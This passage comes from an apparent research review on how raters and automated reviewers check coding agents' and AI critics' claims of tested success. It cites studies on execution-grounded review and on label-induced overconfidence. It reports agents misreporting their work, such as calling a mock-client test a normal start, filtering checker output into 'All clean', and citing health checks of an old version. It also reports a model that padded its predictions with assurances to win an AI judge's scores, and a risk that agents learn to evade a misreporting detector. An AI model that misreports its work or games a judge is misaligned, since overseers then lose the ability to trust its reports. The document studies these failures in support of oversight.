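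The agents had often done real work and run real checks. One tested a plugin with a mock client, saw it start in 19 milliseconds, and told the user it should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. Another filtered a code checker's output down to a line showing 236 files checked and no fixes applied, then reported "All clean". That line can appear even when there are errors, and a later check found an error. A third reported that a new fix was running and healthy in production, but the health check had examined an older version.

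Rerunning the plugin test would not have corrected the report, because it would have reproduced the 19-millisecond success. The user needed to know that the client was a mock. A rater should receive the exact command, the complete output, the version of the code and a list of anything that was replaced. These records should come from the machine that ran the test. Yang and colleagues cite an AI system that predicts what software tools will print. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, and an AI judge gave it higher scores even though it was no more accurate.

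The 37% figure doesn't estimate how often critics misdescribe their tests. These agents were reporting success in their own work, not failure in someone else's as a critic does, and all the conversations came from public projects. But a critic can also make a broad claim from a narrow result, for instance by running an exploit on an old version and reporting that the current one is vulnerable.

Software can do much of the comparison. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that checks each claim against the record, using a list of common kinds of misreporting. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. The same model, asked only to look for unfaithful claims, found 60% of them, and 79% of its flags were correct. Yang and colleagues warn that training agents against such a detector could teach the agents to evade it.

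### The case for execution

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, by Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), gives the best argument for relying on execution. They asked when a weaker model can judge whether a stronger coding agent has solved a problem. They call a disputed requirement "groundable" if the reviewer has an independent check that can determine whether the code meets it.

The main data are 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix reported problems in Python projects. The projects' official tests showed that 101 of the attempts were defective, usually because of missing behaviour, which is hard to see in a list of changes. One patch for Django was supposed to reject any value other than true or false. It checked whether the value was in `(True, False)`, but Python treats 1 as equal to `True`, so the patch still accepted 1.

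Six models reviewed the patches and could answer "accept", "reject" or "uncertain". In one condition they saw organised but unchecked notes about the changes and possible omissions. In another they also saw whether the patch had passed the official tests. Guo and colleagues used 32 attempts to choose how to present the test results to each model, then measured performance on the other 122. The results for four of the six models follow.

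| Reviewer | Defective patches rejected, notes only | With test results | Correct patches rejected, notes only | With test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 70% | 98% | 75% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 (72B) | 43% | 91% | 44% | 47% |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 28% | 90% | 19% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 100% | 62% | 0% |

Giving reviewers the test results helped far more than using a larger model. The smallest reviewer with the test results outperformed much larger ones that had only the notes. Five of the six models caught more defects and rejected fewer correct patches when they had the results.

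These scores are an upper limit, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, because the reviewers saw the results of the same official tests that determined which patches counted as correct. Even so, Qwen-2.5 got many answers wrong. In 173 of the 198 false rejections that the researchers examined, its verdict contradicted the evidence it cited. It would state that the official tests had failed and then quote the line showing that they had passed.

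In ordinary use nobody has the official tests, so Guo and colleagues also built a system that works without them:

1. It rejects a submission that changes no code.
2. It rejects a patch that introduces an error detectable without running the code.
3. A separate model writes a test from the problem description and the patch. The system keeps the test only if it fails on the original code because the requested behaviour is missing. It then rejects the patch if the test still fails and accepts it if the test passes.
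4. If no usable test emerges, the smallest reviewer votes five times. The system follows the majority, or abstains if the result is "uncertain" or a tie.

On 121 of the attempts, this system reached a verdict 89% of the time, and a third of its verdicts were wrong. It rejected 76% of the defective patches but also 66% of the correct ones. Results on 59 attempts by Gemini 2.5 Pro were similar.

The model in the last step, not execution, caused 19 of the 21 false rejections, often because it gave a verdict when it should have abstained. When a generated test led to a rejection, the rejection was right 82% of the time. A pass was much weaker evidence, since only 30% of the patches accepted because of a passing test were correct.

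Even 82% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because about 70% of all the patches that changed any code were defective. If the patches with usable tests were typical, a failing test only about doubled the odds of a defect. Where 5% of programs are flawed, doubling the odds would raise the chance of a flaw to just under 10%. The 82% also seems to come from only about 11 failing tests, so the true strength of the evidence could be quite different.

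### Who chooses the test

Guo and colleagues write that their evidence comes from execution, "which no narrative can forge". A broken patch will still fail the test, however confidently an agent describes it. Execution gives a rater judging a critique the same protection against invented output.

But a critic that attaches Test C doesn't need to forge anything, because it chooses what to run and what result to expect. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, the agents under review did not write the generated tests, and nobody had set them up to mislead the reviewer, so the results may not carry over to artifacts a critic supplies.

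Independent test writers also make mistakes. One generated test for Django checked for more than the problem description required, so it failed on the original code, the agent's patch and the developers' fix. The system had kept it because it failed on the original code. Guo and colleagues also reran 18 failed tests in faithful copies of the projects' environments, but got no additional verdicts because the tests were faulty.

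A narrative can also change how a reviewer reads a genuine result. The smallest reviewer model voted to reject one correct patch all five times, although the record showed that the official tests had passed. It apparently confused the bug report's long description of the old failure with the new result. Human raters may be less prone to this mistake, but a long, vivid critique above a short test result could still affect how they read it.

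As a precaution, the rater could choose another input, preferably one with an obvious answer. For `days_between`, the rater could ask about a stay from 1 March to 2 March. A hotel would charge for one night, but the critic's reading gives two days, so the misunderstanding is easier to see than in a longer stay. A second model could also write tests from the specification alone, although Guo and colleagues found that tests written without seeing the patch performed worse.

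### Helping people judge behaviour

Experiments on programming tools offer some clues about how to present the evidence. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested an editor that continuously shows the values inside a running program. Seventeen participants judged AI-written suggestions, eight with the live values and nine with an ordinary Run button.

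One task was to find the most common pair of adjacent letters in a text and to settle ties alphabetically. Several suggestions ignored the tie rule. Five of the eight people with live values noticed the problem when they saw two pairs with the same count. Three people without live values accepted a faulty suggestion, one of them relying on a comment that wrongly described the code as settling ties alphabetically. Across two tasks, all six failures to judge the suggestions correctly came from the group without live values, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.206 for each task). Live values reduced mental effort in only one of the tasks.

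A similar display would help with some misleading tests. In Test B, a rater would see that January had 30 days and immediately suspect the calendar. But in Test C, every value inside the function would be right, so the rater would still have to decide whether the answer should be 2 or 3.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, studied that decision more directly by asking 15 programmers to find the correct function among five AI suggestions. Participants succeeded 40% of the time with no help and 84% of the time when they first confirmed or rejected two proposed tests. Confirming or rejecting tests also reduced the mental effort of the task, with no significant difference in time. When participants had to supply the expected results themselves, they succeeded 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than with no help. The software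 also removed suggestions that conflicted with participants' answers, so some of the improvement came from having fewer to compare.

One proposed test asked for the smallest number missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the proposed answer, 0, correctly agreed with it. When the software hid the answer, half the participants said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that these participants might also have agreed with a proposed answer of 3. In another task, though, both proposed tests had wrong answers, and everyone who saw them rejected them.

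It might therefore help to ask raters for their own answer before showing them the critic's answer beside the sentence from the specification. If the two answers differed, raters would know where to look, even if the mistake was their own. O'Brien and colleagues cite experiments in which making people engage with a task before they saw an AI's answer reduced overreliance, though it took more effort.

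Clearer presentation can make raters more confident in wrong judgments. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve people looked for errors in a web-browsing agent's answers. With a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before. Earlier participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A neat list of completed checks could reassure raters in the same way.

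### "Verified" as a label

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to be careful about labelling every test that survives a fresh run and a control run "verified". In the experiment, 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent and had to pass automatic checks before submitting each one. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

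In two of each participant's tasks, the agent's code passed the checks but contained a defect. Participants fixed only 28 of these 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Everyone worked with the checks, so the experiment can't show how much of this confidence came from the checks passing. It does show that a general warning in the instructions is not enough. Seeing the agent visibly fail didn't help for long either. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty.

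A "verified" label can also become misleading if the checking behind it gets less thorough. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written materials for a university course, found that students treated the label as a reason to trust the materials without checking everything themselves. That was reasonable while a tutor they knew was doing the checking, but if the volume of material grew faster than the tutor's time, the same label would appear on material that had received only a cursory check. The study recommends recording who checked what, and when. Rahman and colleagues similarly recommend that code review tools separate an AI's claims from what a person has validated.

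For Test C, such a record could read:

- **Fresh run:** failed on a clean machine; expected 3, returned 2.
- **Control run:** not done, because no trusted version was available.
- **Mocks:** none.
- **Specification:** "count the start day but not the end day".
- **Left to the rater:** whether that sentence requires 3.

A "verified" label would have described the fresh run accurately but hidden the one point that matters. Nobody has yet tested whether raters make better decisions with a record like this, and they might skim a longer one. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) raises the question of how much material people can take in before their judgement suffers, but does not answer it.

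### Spending the rater's time

Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They presumably spent some of the extra time on repairs. Even so, careful checking takes minutes per item, and raters who judge thousands of critiques will be under pressure to skip it.

Machines can do the fresh runs and many of the control runs before a rater sees anything. In the earlier example of 1,000 programs, a rater would need more than ten hours to check the 125 failing tests at five minutes each. If control runs exposed 80% of the false alarms, 49 tests would remain, which would take about four hours at the same pace. A larger share of the remaining false alarms would probably come from misread specifications, though, so the rater might need longer for each.

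It makes sense for raters to spend the saved time checking the expected value. Meta's engineers could often say in seconds whether they had intended a change, but raters need the specification and probably some experience. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who rated themselves advanced in Python fixed 57% of the hidden defects, compared with 17% for beginners. Latif and colleagues found that about half of developers with eight or more years of experience said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it, compared with at most 13% of any less experienced group.

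Raters will run out of time before resolving some critiques. Letting them answer "uncertain", as Guo and colleagues let their reviewers do, keeps guesses out of the training data. Some methods made fewer errors than Guo and colleagues' system, but they abstained on 25% to 66% of the patches, so this kind of accuracy can leave many patches unjudged. If developers discard the uncertain cases, they will also lose many of the misread specifications, and the critic will get little correction for the mistakes that raters find hardest to detect. Sending a sample of those cases to someone who knows the code would cost more, but would show how often the critic had been right.
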